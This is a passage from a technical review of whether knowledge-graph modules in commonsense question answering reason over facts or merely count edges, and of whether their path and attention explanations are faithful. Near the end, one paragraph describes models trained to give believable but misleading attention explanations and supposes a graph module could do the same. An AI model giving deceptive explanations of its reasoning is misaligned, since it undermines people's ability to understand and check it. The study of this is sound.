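QAT is the best evidence that a graph module can extract more than a count. Park and colleagues turn each edge, and each path of two edges between a question concept and an answer concept, into a vector. The vector contains the relations, the node types and the difference between the pretrained vectors of the two end concepts. A Transformer, the type of network that language models use, processes these vectors together with the words of the question. Park and colleagues got 75.4% on CommonsenseQA with vectors for edges and paths,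 compared with 73.8% with vectors for concepts and 73.9% when a graph neural network had processed the concept vectors first.

So Park and colleagues agree with the earlier studies that relations matter more than concepts. But unlike the counter, QAT can weight an edge according to the question, for example by giving more weight to AtLocation when someone asks where a child would sit, and it has some information about which concepts an edge joins. Either difference could explain its 0.9-point lead on CommonsenseQA. The lead is about three standard errors if one considers only the variation between training runs, but about one if one also includes the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

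### Does equal accuracy mean that graph modules count?

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing graph modules "may just perform some simple reasoning such as counting". The accuracy results alone don't establish this, because different methods can reach the same score. QA-GNN and the counter each raise the number of correct answers on CommonsenseQA by some 60 to 70, but they could do so on different questions and for different reasons.

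Wang and colleagues compare which questions the models get right. They find that the counter's correct answers overlap most with those of QA-GNN, then MHGRN, then RoBERTa without a graph, and least with those of ALBERT, a different language model. They take this as evidence that the counter behaves much like the other graph-based systems and reasons about as well as they do.

The order of the overlaps is weak evidence for that, because it is also the order of accuracy, and a more accurate model has more correct answers to share. If the models' successes were independent, the expected overlap between two models would be the product of their accuracies. The counter would then share correct answers with QA-GNN on 54.7% of all questions, with MHGRN on 53.0% and with RoBERTa on 51.2%, which is the same order as the observed overlaps.

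The 69% overlap between two training runs of the counter is a useful baseline because both runs use the same mechanism. At that overlap, exactly one of the two runs is right on roughly 136 questions, almost twice the number by which the counter beats the text encoder. With this much variation between runs of the same model, comparing single runs can hardly show whether QA-GNN and the counter benefit from the graph on the same questions.

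A more direct test would be to replace the concepts in a trained QA-GNN's subgraphs with unrelated ones, while keeping every relation, node type and connection in place. This could not change the counter's graph score. If QA-GNN's answers also stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it uses its graph in a similar way. If many of them changed, it must use the concepts somehow. Raman and colleagues did something similar when they gave a frozen MHGRN random vectors, which removed most of its gain on CommonsenseQA. But they randomised the concept and relation vectors together, and scrambling the relations would also hurt a counter.

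The relation-swapping result on CommonsenseQA is consistent with a model that counts edges by type, since swapping mixes up the types. But a model that chained facts would lose its gain too, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

The counter's success shows that edge types and connections contain enough information to match the accuracy of the best graph modules of 2021 on these benchmarks. A score of 73% or 74% on CommonsenseQA is therefore not evidence that a system chains facts along a path.

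The facts in the graph still matter. The counter's answers depend on its graph input, so it uses knowledge in the weakest of the three senses. They also depend partly on which facts the graph states. If ConceptNet had no edge between "desk" and "schoolroom", or had a different relation there, the score for "schoolroom" would change. But the counter can't connect a fact to its meaning. If "volcano" were one of the choices, it would treat (desk, AtLocation, volcano) exactly like (desk, AtLocation, schoolroom). It relies on the people and databases behind ConceptNet to have recorded the sensible link and not the absurd one.

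### Questions that the graph has to answer

All these results come from multiple-choice questions that a language model can often answer without help. In other tasks the system has to find the answer in the graph, for example the director of a film in which a certain actor appeared. According to the conference slides of Wang and colleagues, the counter also outperformed other graph neural networks on MetaQA, a set of such questions about films. This is surprising because the relation that matters depends on the question, and the counter in their paper gives each type of edge the same value for every question. The version for MetaQA presumably let the question influence the values.

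The choice of graph module makes a difference on harder questions. *GNN-RAG* (2024) uses a graph neural network to retrieve information from a knowledge graph and passes it to the language model LLaMA2-Chat-7B, which answers the question. On ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions usually require several facts, the system's first answer was correct 61.7% of the time with a strong graph network called ReaRev. With two weaker networks, GraftNet and NSM, it was correct 51.9% and 52.5% of the time. The comparison doesn't include a counter, but the gap of more than nine points is far larger than any difference between the counter and the later modules on CommonsenseQA.

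## Why would counting edges point to the right answer?

Counting edges can help only if right answers tend to have more links, or different types of links, to the question's concepts than wrong answers do. When Lin and colleagues introduced KagNet, they wrote that shorter and denser connections between question and answer concepts could make an answer more plausible. On CommonsenseQA, there is a specific reason to expect such a difference, because the questions come from ConceptNet, the graph that the models receive.

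### How workers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions

Talmor and colleagues started from ConceptNet's triples and dropped general relations such as RelatedTo, along with already heavily studied ones such as IsA. This left 22 relations and 236,208 triples. They formed sets of three triples that shared a source concept and a relation. For example, one set links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" by AtLocation. A crowd worker saw these four concepts, but not the relation, and wrote three questions about a river, one for each of the other concepts as the answer. For "waterfall", the question was where on a river one could hold up a cup to catch water.

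Each question then needed two more wrong choices. The worker picked one ("pebble") from the other concepts that ConceptNet links to "river" by the same relation, and made up the other ("mountain"). Four of the five choices therefore have that link to the source concept, and only the one the worker wrote may lack it. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) describes both added choices as unrelated to the source concept in ConceptNet, but this contradicts the benchmark creators' account.

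### How much the shared link can help

Suppose a model can only rule out choices without the link and has to guess among the rest. If a share s of the handwritten choices lack the link, its expected accuracy is

s × 1/4 + (1 − s) × 1/5 = 20% + 5s percentage points.

So the shared link can lift a guesser to 25% at most. (If both added choices lacked the link, the limit would be 33%.)

MHGRN scored almost exactly this, 24.7%, when Aglionby and Teufel removed the text vector from its final network and kept the right graphs. With shuffled graphs, it scored about 20%. Perhaps the graph module had learned little more than to rule out the unlinked choice, though other weak clues could give the same score. QA-GNN reached 30.5% with a frozen text encoder, so it must have had more information than which choice was unlinked.

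A full model can gain more, because its text encoder has already narrowed the choice. RoBERTa-large alone gets 31.3% of the questions wrong. If its errors fall equally on the four wrong choices, it picks the handwritten one on 7.8% of questions. Ruling that choice out would add 2.0 points if the model then guessed among the other four, and 3.9 points if its second choice were right half the time. MHGRN's published gain of 2.4 points is within this range. The Graph Soft Counter's gain of 5.8 points is above it, and would require the encoder's second choice to be right about three quarters of the time or the encoder to pick the handwritten choices unusually often.

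The counter's edge values also suggest that it doesn't rely on the shared link. About 47% of the questions come from AtLocation triples, so a counter that relied on the shared link should give a high value to AtLocation edges between question and answer concepts. But the values of these edges aren't among the 30 highest that Wang and colleagues list, so each is below 0.04. Among edges between question and answer concepts, "is" (0.31), "has property" (0.24) and "desires" (0.22) have the highest values. Almost every choice has the shared link, so the counter may have learned that the link does little to identify the right one.

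Even the higher values are small. The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so an edge worth 0.31 multiplies a choice's odds by e^0.31, or about 1.4. That can change the answer when the text encoder scores two choices almost equally, but not when it scores one clearly higher. Such small effects probably couldn't add 5.8 points on their own, and part of the gain may come from a text encoder that trained better in these runs.

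### Clues from the rest of the question

The source concept is only one of the concepts in a question. The worker also had to add details that fit one answer and exclude the others, and those details can have links of their own. In the river question, "water" is probably more closely connected to "waterfall" than to "bridge". Talmor and colleagues told workers to avoid words strongly related to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door", but they still found surface clues to the right answer in 35% of a sample of 100 development questions.

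Counting edges might be especially useful when the answer has to meet several conditions, as it does in 23% of the sampled questions. One asks what you can use to store a book while travelling. The right answer is "suitcase", and one wrong choice is "library of congress". Both are related to books, but only "suitcase" is related to travel, so counting edges to all the question's concepts would tend to favour it. BERT-large answered only 23.8% of these questions correctly, leaving much room for improvement. Nobody seems to have checked whether graph modules help most on such questions.

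There is some direct evidence that association in ConceptNet predicts the answer. One of Talmor and colleagues' baselines, which was not trained on the benchmark, picks the choice whose vector is most similar to the average vector of the question's words. It scored 29.1% with vectors derived from ConceptNet, about three standard errors above the 25% limit for the shared link, and 22.3% with ordinary word vectors. When random concepts replaced the wrong choices, the ConceptNet version rose to 54.0%. The careful choice of wrong answers therefore removed most, but not all, of the advantage of association.

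### OpenBookQA was filtered against word association

For OpenBookQA, Mihaylov and colleagues had each worker write a question from a science fact. The workers didn't use ConceptNet, so the writing process didn't guarantee any answer choice a link in it. The worker then gave the question to two programs, one based on text search and one on word association, and had to rewrite it if either program answered correctly.

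This filter puts any method that measures how closely an answer is associated with the question at a disadvantage. A solver that scores choices by how often their words occur together with the question's words in a large collection of text got 21.2%, slightly below chance. In one question, about what happens as a car approaches you in the night, all four choices begin with "the headlights", so the association between "car" and "headlights" doesn't help to choose between them. The correct choice is that the headlights become more intense, but a wrong one mentions the dark, which is closely associated with "night".

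ConceptNet's links differ from co-occurrence in text, so a model that counts them could still find something useful. But the answer choices contain a clue that a model can use without any facts. Mihaylov and colleagues trained a model to judge how plausible each choice was as an answer to some science question, without showing it the actual question, and it scored 49.6%.

That may explain a puzzling result from the shuffling experiments. With a frozen text encoder and the right graphs, QA-GNN scored 40.7% on OpenBookQA and 30.5% on CommonsenseQA, even though CommonsenseQA is more closely connected to ConceptNet. The right subgraph contains the concepts of the answer choice, and a module that identified plausible answers from these concepts could score above 40% without using any edges. Shuffling removes the concepts along with the facts, so accuracy would fall to chance, as it did. A counter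 can't use the identity of the concepts, but the score it gives a choice rises with the number of them. This could help a little, since the right answer is more often the longest choice (18.6% of questions) than the shortest (3.6%).

### What the retrieved subgraphs contain

Counting edges only requires links that correlate with right answers, whereas reasoning along paths requires the particular facts that answer the question. ConceptNet often links two concepts without containing the needed fact. For example, the question "What do audiences clap for?" was written from an AtLocation triple, but where audiences are found doesn't explain why they clap. Talmor and colleagues note that the workers who wrote the questions never saw the relation, so they often asked about a different one.

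Many of the other edges are too vague to serve as a step in an argument. RelatedTo means only that two concepts have something to do with each other. The workers' triples did not include it, but the usual retrieval method puts it back into the subgraphs. The counter also seems to make little use of it, as no RelatedTo edge is among its 30 highest values.

*CIKQA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2022) measured how often retrieved facts suffice to answer a question. Five people judged the facts retrieved for each of 598 CommonsenseQA questions, which had been reduced to two choices each. At least four of the five considered the facts accurate and sufficient for only 59 questions, or 10%. The share may differ for the subgraphs that MHGRN and QA-GNN receive, because most of the facts in *CIKQA* came from ASER, a graph of events extracted automatically from text, and its subgraphs averaged only about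 three edges. But the study does show that sufficiency matters. Across four tasks, a model that received the facts as text beat BERT-base by 15.3 points on questions with sufficient facts, compared with 4.2 points on all questions.

If poor retrieval holds graph modules back, better facts should raise their accuracy. Aglionby and Teufel tested this in their study of triple selection. They took a program trained to find facts that explain answers to science questions and used it to rank ConceptNet's triples by relevance to each question and answer choice. One version of their method keeps only the top triples, up to 40, and the concepts found in the question and answer. Six others also make the subgraph connected or nearly so, either by adding edges until all its concepts are joined or by using the ranking to guide the search for paths.

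The table gives average accuracy in percent. For the standard method, it averages over five subgraph sizes.

| Subgraph | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text encoder only) | 69.53 | 69.53 | 62.07 | 62.07 |
| Standard retrieval | 69.12 | 69.82 | 65.24 | 65.77 |
| Top-ranked triples only | 69.76 | 69.92 | 62.73 | 64.47 |
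| Ranking used, subgraph connected (average of six) | 69.63 | 69.82 | 64.40 | 64.49 |

On CommonsenseQA, the best new version beats the best standard one by 0.5 points (six questions) for MHGRN and 0.3 points (four questions) for QA-GNN. Aglionby and Teufel found these differences statistically significant and took them as a sign that the models use the better facts. On average, though, QA-GNN gains nothing from the ranking. On OpenBookQA, where the ranking program should work best, every new version scored below the best standard one.

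The size of the subgraph hardly affects accuracy either. On CommonsenseQA, the top-ranked triples give an average subgraph of 50 concepts and 28 edges. Joining 50 concepts takes at least 49 edges, so a subgraph of this size has at least 22 separate pieces and will often have no path from question to answer. The largest connected version averages 206 concepts and 250 edges. MHGRN scored 69.8% with the small subgraphs and 70.0% with the large ones, and QA-GNN scored 69.9% with both. A model that depended on complete paths should have done worse with the small subgraphs. But a model that counted edges should also have scored differently when their number changed ninefold, at least if the extra edges were informative. The simplest explanation is that the graph added almost nothing to these models, whose scores are all within about a point of the text encoder's.

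The method of finding concepts affected accuracy more on OpenBookQA than on CommonsenseQA. Replacing word matching with vector comparison raised OpenBookQA accuracy by 2.4 points for MHGRN and 2.1 for QA-GNN in the simplest connected version. On CommonsenseQA, the same change lowered MHGRN's accuracy by 0.3 points and raised QA-GNN's by 0.8. Aglionby and Teufel suggest that word matching already works well on CommonsenseQA because its questions were written from ConceptNet's concepts.

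### What each explanation predicts

The experiments so far leave three explanations of what a graph module does. It may not use the graph, it may count edges, or it may reason along paths. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the results. The first three rows cover models whose graphs were corrupted after training, and the last covers models trained on the wrong graphs.

| Change to the graph | No use | Edge counting | Path reasoning | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
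|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation replacement | Gain stays | Gain shrinks or disappears if the counter separates relations, otherwise stays | Gain disappears | Disappeared | 93–100% stayed |
| Edge rewiring | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Disappeared | 83–96% stayed |
| Edge deletion | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Disappeared | 93–100% stayed |
| Shuffled graphs | No loss | Falls to text-only level | Falls to text-only level | Fell by 0.5–0.6 points | No consistent change |

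The first explanation fails for the models that Raman and colleagues tested on CommonsenseQA. So does the idea that the models count edges without regard to relation type, because relation replacement leaves every connection in place and wouldn't change that count. The models could still be counting edges by relation type or reasoning along paths, and these corruptions can't distinguish the two. Half of the gain survived the implausible relations that the learned policy introduced, which fits counting better, unless the policy also put helpful signals into the graph.

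The deletion result on OpenBookQA is hard to explain by edge counting. Deletion left almost no edges to count, yet nearly all the gain remained. The obvious reading is that these models weren't counting edges on this benchmark, or weren't using them at all.

This conflicts less than it may seem to with the counter's success on OpenBookQA. The counter answers only about eight more questions correctly there than the better text-only baseline. Deleting its edges should therefore lose about eight correct answers, too few for a 500-question test to detect reliably. The experiments also used different models. Raman and colleagues report using BERT-base as their text encoder, while Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, and MHGRN may have learned something other than counting. The counter's gain is much larger with AristoRoBERTa, at 8.3 points, so deleting edges from that trained model would be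 a far better test.

Differences in training probably explain the last row for CommonsenseQA. If Aglionby and Teufel's models had learned to gain as much from counting as the Graph Soft Counter does, training on shuffled graphs should have lowered their scores by over five points. But the graph had hardly improved their scores in the first place. Counting is therefore a good candidate for what successful graph modules do on CommonsenseQA, though it poorly describes modules that showed no gain after training.

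### Is association a kind of knowledge?

Defenders of graph modules could reply that the strength of an association is commonsense knowledge. People know that suitcases go with travel without needing a chain of facts. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021) takes this possibility seriously and compares ConceptNet with the largest collection of English word associations, which records the words that spontaneously come to people's minds. A count of ConceptNet's edges also summarises many human judgements.

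The reply seems right as far as it goes, and the counter's information isn't worthless. But accepting the reply means giving up the claims that the model reasons along paths and that a path is the reason for the answer. The reply also fits poorly with the purpose of CommonsenseQA, which Talmor and colleagues designed to capture "common sense beyond associations".

Association also doesn't reflect what a question asks about the things it mentions. Suppose the question about where the speaker would not want a fox instead asked where a fox would want to be. If the system matched the same concepts, a counter would give every choice the same graph score as before, so any difference between the two answers would have to come from the text encoder.

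## Do the highlighted paths explain the model's answers?

One CommonsenseQA question says that James chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal, and asks what type of cards he chose instead. The answer is "handwritten". Raman and colleagues report the path explanation that MHGRN gave for it:

print –Antonym→ handwritten.

After their learned policy had changed the relations in the graph, the explanation became

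print –NotDesires→ handwritten.

The first path looks like a good reason for the answer and the second is nonsense, yet the example comes from a set of questions that MHGRN answered correctly. Whether either path explains the answer depends on how MHGRN selected it and what else influenced the answer.

### How attention picks out a path

The program that extracts MHGRN's path explanation takes the highest weight for the answer concept, the path length and the path in turn. For a path with a single edge, such as the one from "print" to "handwritten", Feng and colleagues make the weight proportional to

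exp( f(question, s) + δ(Antonym, s) + g(answer, s) ),

where s is the text vector, "question" and "answer" are the types of the two concepts, and f, δ and g are small networks. Longer paths add a δ for every further relation and a score for each pair of neighbouring relations. The pair score is meant to hold down illogical sequences, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf.

Neither "print" nor "handwritten" appears in this formula. If another concept in the question had an Antonym edge to "handwritten", its path would get the same weight, and the program would have to pick one arbitrarily. So the weight determines the kind of path, and the words in the explanation come from whichever path of that kind the subgraph contains.

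The text encoder also affects the choice, because the score for each relation depends on the text. The question contains the word "instead", which suggests a contrast, and a trained encoder could raise the score for Antonym as a result. The displayed path would then reflect information the encoder had extracted from the sentence.

Taking the highest weight three times in a row hides how much of the total weight the path received. If the chosen concept has a pooling weight of 0.7, the chosen length has 0.6 and the path has 0.3, the path has roughly 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 13% of the weight, but the explanation shows only that path. Some information about "handwritten" also reaches the final network through the concept's own vector, without passing along any path.

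Yasunaga and colleagues trace QA-GNN's attention weights with a search that can start from question concepts or answer choices. In one example, high weights lead from the context node through "crab", a question concept, and through "salt water", an answer choice, to "sea" and "ocean", which they describe as bridging the reasoning. But a search that starts from an answer choice would probably find a bridge to many wrong choices too. Yasunaga and colleagues also changed a question's topic or negation and found that the attention weights and the answer changed accordingly. The text encoder also receives the altered question, so it could have caused both changes even if the answer did not depend on the weights.

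### How people rated the paths

Raman and colleagues took questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, apparently 30 from each benchmark, and extracted the top path for every answer choice, including the wrong ones. Three people rated each path for readability (whether it makes sense) and usability (whether it is relevant to the question and that answer choice). For each measure, the researchers took the majority rating for each path and averaged these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

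| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readability | CommonsenseQA, usability | OpenBookQA, readability | OpenBookQA, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Perturbed by the learned policy | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Usability is probably low partly because the averages include wrong choices. If every correct choice had a relevant path and no wrong choice did, the average would be only 0.20 on CommonsenseQA and 0.25 on OpenBookQA. The true graph's scores of 0.081 and 0.111 therefore mean that at most about 40% and 44% of the correct answers had a usable path. Those shares matter more than the averages, since a user would normally see only the path for the chosen answer.

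A path to a wrong answer can still be readable, because it can make sense as a statement about the world. But the raters found only about 36% of the true graph's paths readable, so the reasonable-looking examples in the original papers are not typical of what MHGRN highlights.

On CommonsenseQA, the nonsensical relations lowered readability by only 0.007, or about one path in 150, although the program that scores triples rated the perturbed facts far less plausible than the true ones. Raman and colleagues suggest that even a random piece of ConceptNet often overlaps with a CommonsenseQA question, because the questions come from ConceptNet. That could explain why usability held up, but not why readability did, since sharing words with the question doesn't make a path more sensible as a statement.

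The raters' disagreement may be a better explanation. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance),

where P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree. The study's kappa was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters called 30% of paths readable, for example, two of them would agree by chance on 58%, and a kappa of 0.19 would mean that they agreed on 66%. A majority vote among three such raters is still noisy. There is also an error somewhere in the reporting, since the example with the printed cards gives the true path a usability of 2.0 on a scale that ends at 1. The fall in readability on OpenBookQA, from 0.357 to 0.199, is harder to attribute to noise because it corresponds to about 19 paths out of 120.

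Raman and colleagues conclude that MHGRN successfully uses paths that people struggle to read, and so processes the graph differently from people. This assumes that MHGRN used the highlighted paths. A correct answer doesn't show that it did, because the text encoder may have found the answer. If the model didn't use the paths, people's ratings of them can't tell us how it processes the graph.

The study tests plausibility, and it shows fairly clearly that most of the paths would not convince a reader. It can't establish whether the paths are faithful, because people might approve of a path that had no effect on the answer or reject one that raised the answer's score. The second could happen if the graph module had learned to give a high value to Antonym or NotDesires.

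### What a path from the graph module leaves out

Aglionby and Teufel have an argument against path explanations that doesn't depend on what people think of the paths, or on whether attention is reliable. It has three premises:

1. The model chooses its answer from both the text vector and the graph vector.
2. The text encoder contributes information that is relevant to the choice.
3. The program that produces the explanation selects concepts and edges from the graph module's input only.

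The explanation therefore omits some of the information the whole model uses to answer, and they consider its faithfulness low for that reason.

The first and third premises describe how these systems work. The second is an empirical claim, but it is hard to deny. Aglionby and Teufel say it is infeasible for a pretrained encoder not to contribute, and their results with shuffled graphs support this.

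The argument shows that the highlighted paths leave out the text encoder's contribution, but not how large that contribution is. Aglionby and Teufel themselves treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the omission would be harmless if the encoder only identified what the question was asking and the graph module did the rest. But the text encoder alone comes within a few points of the full model's accuracy, so on most questions its contribution could have been enough to determine the answer.

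Adding the text encoder's contribution to the explanation would be difficult. Explanations of text encoders usually score each word, which Aglionby and Teufel consider too specific when the reader wants to know which facts the model used. A high score for "instead" can't be combined with a path from "print" to "handwritten" into a single argument.

Even if a highlighted path doesn't explain the whole answer, it seems that it could in principle faithfully explain the graph module's contribution, provided that the system presents it as explaining only that. Showing this would require evidence that the module favoured the chosen answer and that the highlighted path was responsible.

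In a model that adds a text score to a graph score, as the Graph Soft Counter does, it is easy to check whether the graph supported the answer. Suppose the text scores are 2.0 for "schoolroom" and 1.5 for "library", and the graph scores are 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the model answers "schoolroom" even though "library" has the higher graph score. A program that displayed a path to "schoolroom" would wrongly suggest that the graph favoured that answer over "library". MHGRN passes its text and graph vectors through a further network, so the graph's contribution depends on the text and has to be estimated. One way is to substitute an average graph vector and record how the gap between the two leading choices changes.

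Such conflicts may be common. When Zhai and Zubiaga (2023) disconnected the text encoder from a trained MHGRN, about half of its CommonsenseQA answers changed, although the disturbance itself may have caused some of the changes. Their paper, *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning*, attributes spurious explanations partly to this kind of divergence and proposes a measure of it called LM-KG Fidelity.

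To show that a particular path was responsible for an answer, researchers would have to remove it and compare the effect with that of removing other paths. The experiments with corrupted and shuffled graphs changed the whole graph at once, so they don't test individual paths. If the module mostly counts edges, removing any edge of a given type would lower the score by the same amount, so no single path would explain the answer.

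### Does a high attention weight mean that a path mattered?

Without such removal tests, the case for path explanations rests on the attention weights. Researchers had already debated whether attention explains the predictions of models that read text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposed that attention weights are a faithful explanation only if they agree with other measures of how much each input matters, and if different weights would lead to a different prediction.

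They mainly tested models in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and attention combines the resulting vectors. To measure a word's importance, they either removed it and recorded the change in the output or calculated how sensitive the output was to it. They then compared how importance and attention ranked the words, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With the sensitivity measure, τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

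The models also failed the second requirement. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006 in that example.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace adjusted the weights separately for each text. When a model reduces a 179-word review to a single number, many sets of weights will inevitably give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can provide an explanation even if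 it isn't the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions with very different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But when they gave the weights to a simpler network that reads each word separately, its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ. So ordinary attention contains information about which words matter, even though different weights can produce the same predictions.

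The two papers disagree about less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should make people wary of treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, but that prior work on plausible explanations remains valid. Serrano and Smith (2019) reach a similar position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after testing text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" an input's importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

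Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test may be the most useful idea from this debate for graph modules. They replaced learned attention with equal weights, and F1 fell by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. They concluded that in such cases "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on KagNet. When they removed its attention over paths, accuracy fell from 57.16% to 56.05%, or by about 14 questions. When Feng and colleagues did the same to MHGRN, its accuracy on the development set fell by 1.2 points, or about 15 questions. Both losses are close to the sampling error for tests of this size. Wang and colleagues' counting model uses no attention and is as accurate as QA-GNN, which makes it even less likely that attention is essential on CommonsenseQA.

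The test with alternative weights would be harder to interpret for a graph module than for a text classifier. If someone rearranged MHGRN's path weights and the answer stayed the same, the highlighted path might be one of several that would have worked equally well, or the graph module might not have influenced that answer. To tell which, one would have to look at the graph's contribution to the score as well as the final answer.

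Attention over paths may nevertheless be more reliable in MHGRN than in some other models. Jain and Wallace found that attention matched importance much more closely when the model took a weighted average of separate word vectors. On the hockey and baseball posts, for instance, τ rose from about 0.1 to 0.65. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information between words before attention is applied, so a high weight on one word's vector may reflect its neighbours. The version of MHGRN that Aglionby and Teufel tested is closer to the simple average, because its single graph layer sends messages straight from the concepts' initial vectors. QA-GNN mixes concepts for five rounds, so by the last round a high weight on "ocean" could reflect information from almost anywhere in the subgraph. Jain and Wallace's comparison used text models, however, so this explanation would need testing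 on graphs.

Paths that look convincing can still have these problems. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), researchers trained models to put little attention on a chosen set of words, and people found the attention maps believable. Someone could probably train a graph module in the same way to highlight sensible paths, whether or not it used them.

### Learning which edges the model can do without

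Erasure tests whether the prediction stays the same when part of the input is removed, so it does not depend on what attention means. The ideal version, erasure search, looks for the largest set of edges whose removal leaves the prediction unchanged, and treats the remaining edges as the explanation. Trying every combination is impractical for graphs of realistic size. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) therefore train a small network, GraphMask, to choose which edges to remove.

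For each edge in each layer, GraphMask produces a number z that is close to 0 or 1. It then replaces the message m on that edge with

z · m + (1 − z) · b,

where b is a vector that it learns once for each layer. An edge with z = 1 keeps its message, and an edge with z = 0 carries only the uninformative b. The original model stays frozen while GraphMask learns to keep as few edges as possible, provided that the output stays within a set distance of the original. Using b instead of deleting the edge avoids some of the disturbance that affected Raman and colleagues' deletion test.

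GraphMask also selects edges with a rule learned from many examples, using only the information available to the model at that point. A separate search on each example can find a small set of edges that happens to give the right output, even though the model originally relied on many more. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias.

The demonstration used a counting task in which a model received a star-shaped graph with coloured edges and had to decide whether one named colour had more edges than another. The correct explanation consists of all the edges in those two colours. The table reports, as percentages, precision (the share of selected edges that belong in the explanation), recall (the share of the explanation's edges that the method selected) and F1, which combines the two.

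| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer, which learns a soft mask for each example | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask trained on each example separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients, based on sensitivity | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search kept only one edge, because one edge of the winning colour is enough to produce the same answer. Similarly, if a graph module for CommonsenseQA counts edges by type, as the Graph Soft Counter does, a method that returns one path will make it look as though the module reasoned from one fact. An accurate explanation would list the counts.

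Aglionby and Teufel recommend methods such as GraphMask over attention, but they didn't test GraphMask on MHGRN or QA-GNN. Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied it to a system that labels the roles of words in sentences and to one that answers questions from several documents. In the role-labelling system, they found that the model's own gates, which resemble attention weights, were not necessarily informative, because a gate may rescale a message instead of filtering it out.

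For these models, a mask such as GraphMask has a clear advantage over attention because it can discard every edge. Attention weights add up to one, so some path always ranks highest, even when the subgraph is irrelevant to the question. If the text encoder determined the answer, the mask should show that the model didn't need any of the facts in the graph, and a user would learn more from that than from a plausible path.

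GraphMask would still not explain what the text encoder did, so the incompleteness argument applies to masks too. It could also fail to detect that a module counts edges. If a module adds up its messages and GraphMask replaces ten of them with the same vector b, the total is 10b, which still depends on the number of edges. A module that used only that number could therefore give the same answer with every edge masked, and GraphMask would wrongly indicate that the graph had not affected the answer.

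### How model explanations compare with people's

If an explanation faithfully represents the graph module, researchers can use it to check whether the model uses the same facts as people. Raman and colleagues' ratings could not show this. Aglionby's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, compares the facts that models and people use for school science questions.

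Comparing the highlighted paths with human explanations first requires a standard for those explanations, and people disagree about how much detail to include. For example, an explanation of why a steel spoon conducts heat may or may not mention that steel is a metal. *Collecting Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense QA via Counterfactual Annotation* (Aglionby, 2022) describes a procedure that avoids this problem by asking annotators to write an explanation for an altered situation, rather than pick out the key facts directly. The facts that differ between the altered and real situations are the ones that matter for choosing between the answers.

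This approach reflects psychological research, cited in the thesis, which finds that people prefer minimal explanations focused on a specific aspect of the question. MHGRN instead highlights the path with the highest weight in one answer choice's subgraph, and another choice may have a similar path. A fact that links children to schoolrooms doesn't explain why the answer isn't "library" if the graph also links children to libraries.

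Even with the new procedure, annotators' agreement on which facts were necessary was only κ = 0.34, too low for any single human explanation to serve as a strict standard. Agreement was 0.19 in Raman and colleagues' study, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

The thesis then compares the human explanations with those of two models, after changes to the models' architecture had made their explanations more faithful. The average normalised graph edit distance was 0.81. Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or removing a concept or an edge, that turns one graph into another, and it is normalised so that 0 means the graphs are identical. If the measure divided the number of added and removed facts by the total number of facts in both explanations, two explanations of five facts each that shared only one would have a distance of 8/10, or 0.80.

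Aglionby concludes that the models use different facts from those people use. The large distance supports this for the modified models, but the originals may behave differently. In the earlier WorldTree experiments, QA-GNN answered only 47% of the questions correctly with its text encoder frozen, even with a graph made for the task, and a model that often gets the answer wrong can be expected to select the wrong facts. The comparison also doesn't include the distance between different people's explanations. If two annotators' explanations typically differed by 0.6, much of the models' 0.81 distance would reflect the many acceptable ways of explaining an answer.

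## Can a model be built whose graph module does the work?

The simplest way to make a model depend on its graph is to remove or freeze the text encoder, but when Aglionby and Teufel did this, accuracy fell well below that of the text encoder alone. Other researchers have kept the encoder and changed the training. One method teaches a model when its graph is useful and which parts to attend to. Another trains the graph module to give the same answers as the full model. Both sometimes raise accuracy, but a model that counts edges is accurate too, so accuracy can't show that a model trained in either way relies on facts.

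### What a repaired model would have to show

Three tests would provide much better evidence, and each is harder to pass than the one before.

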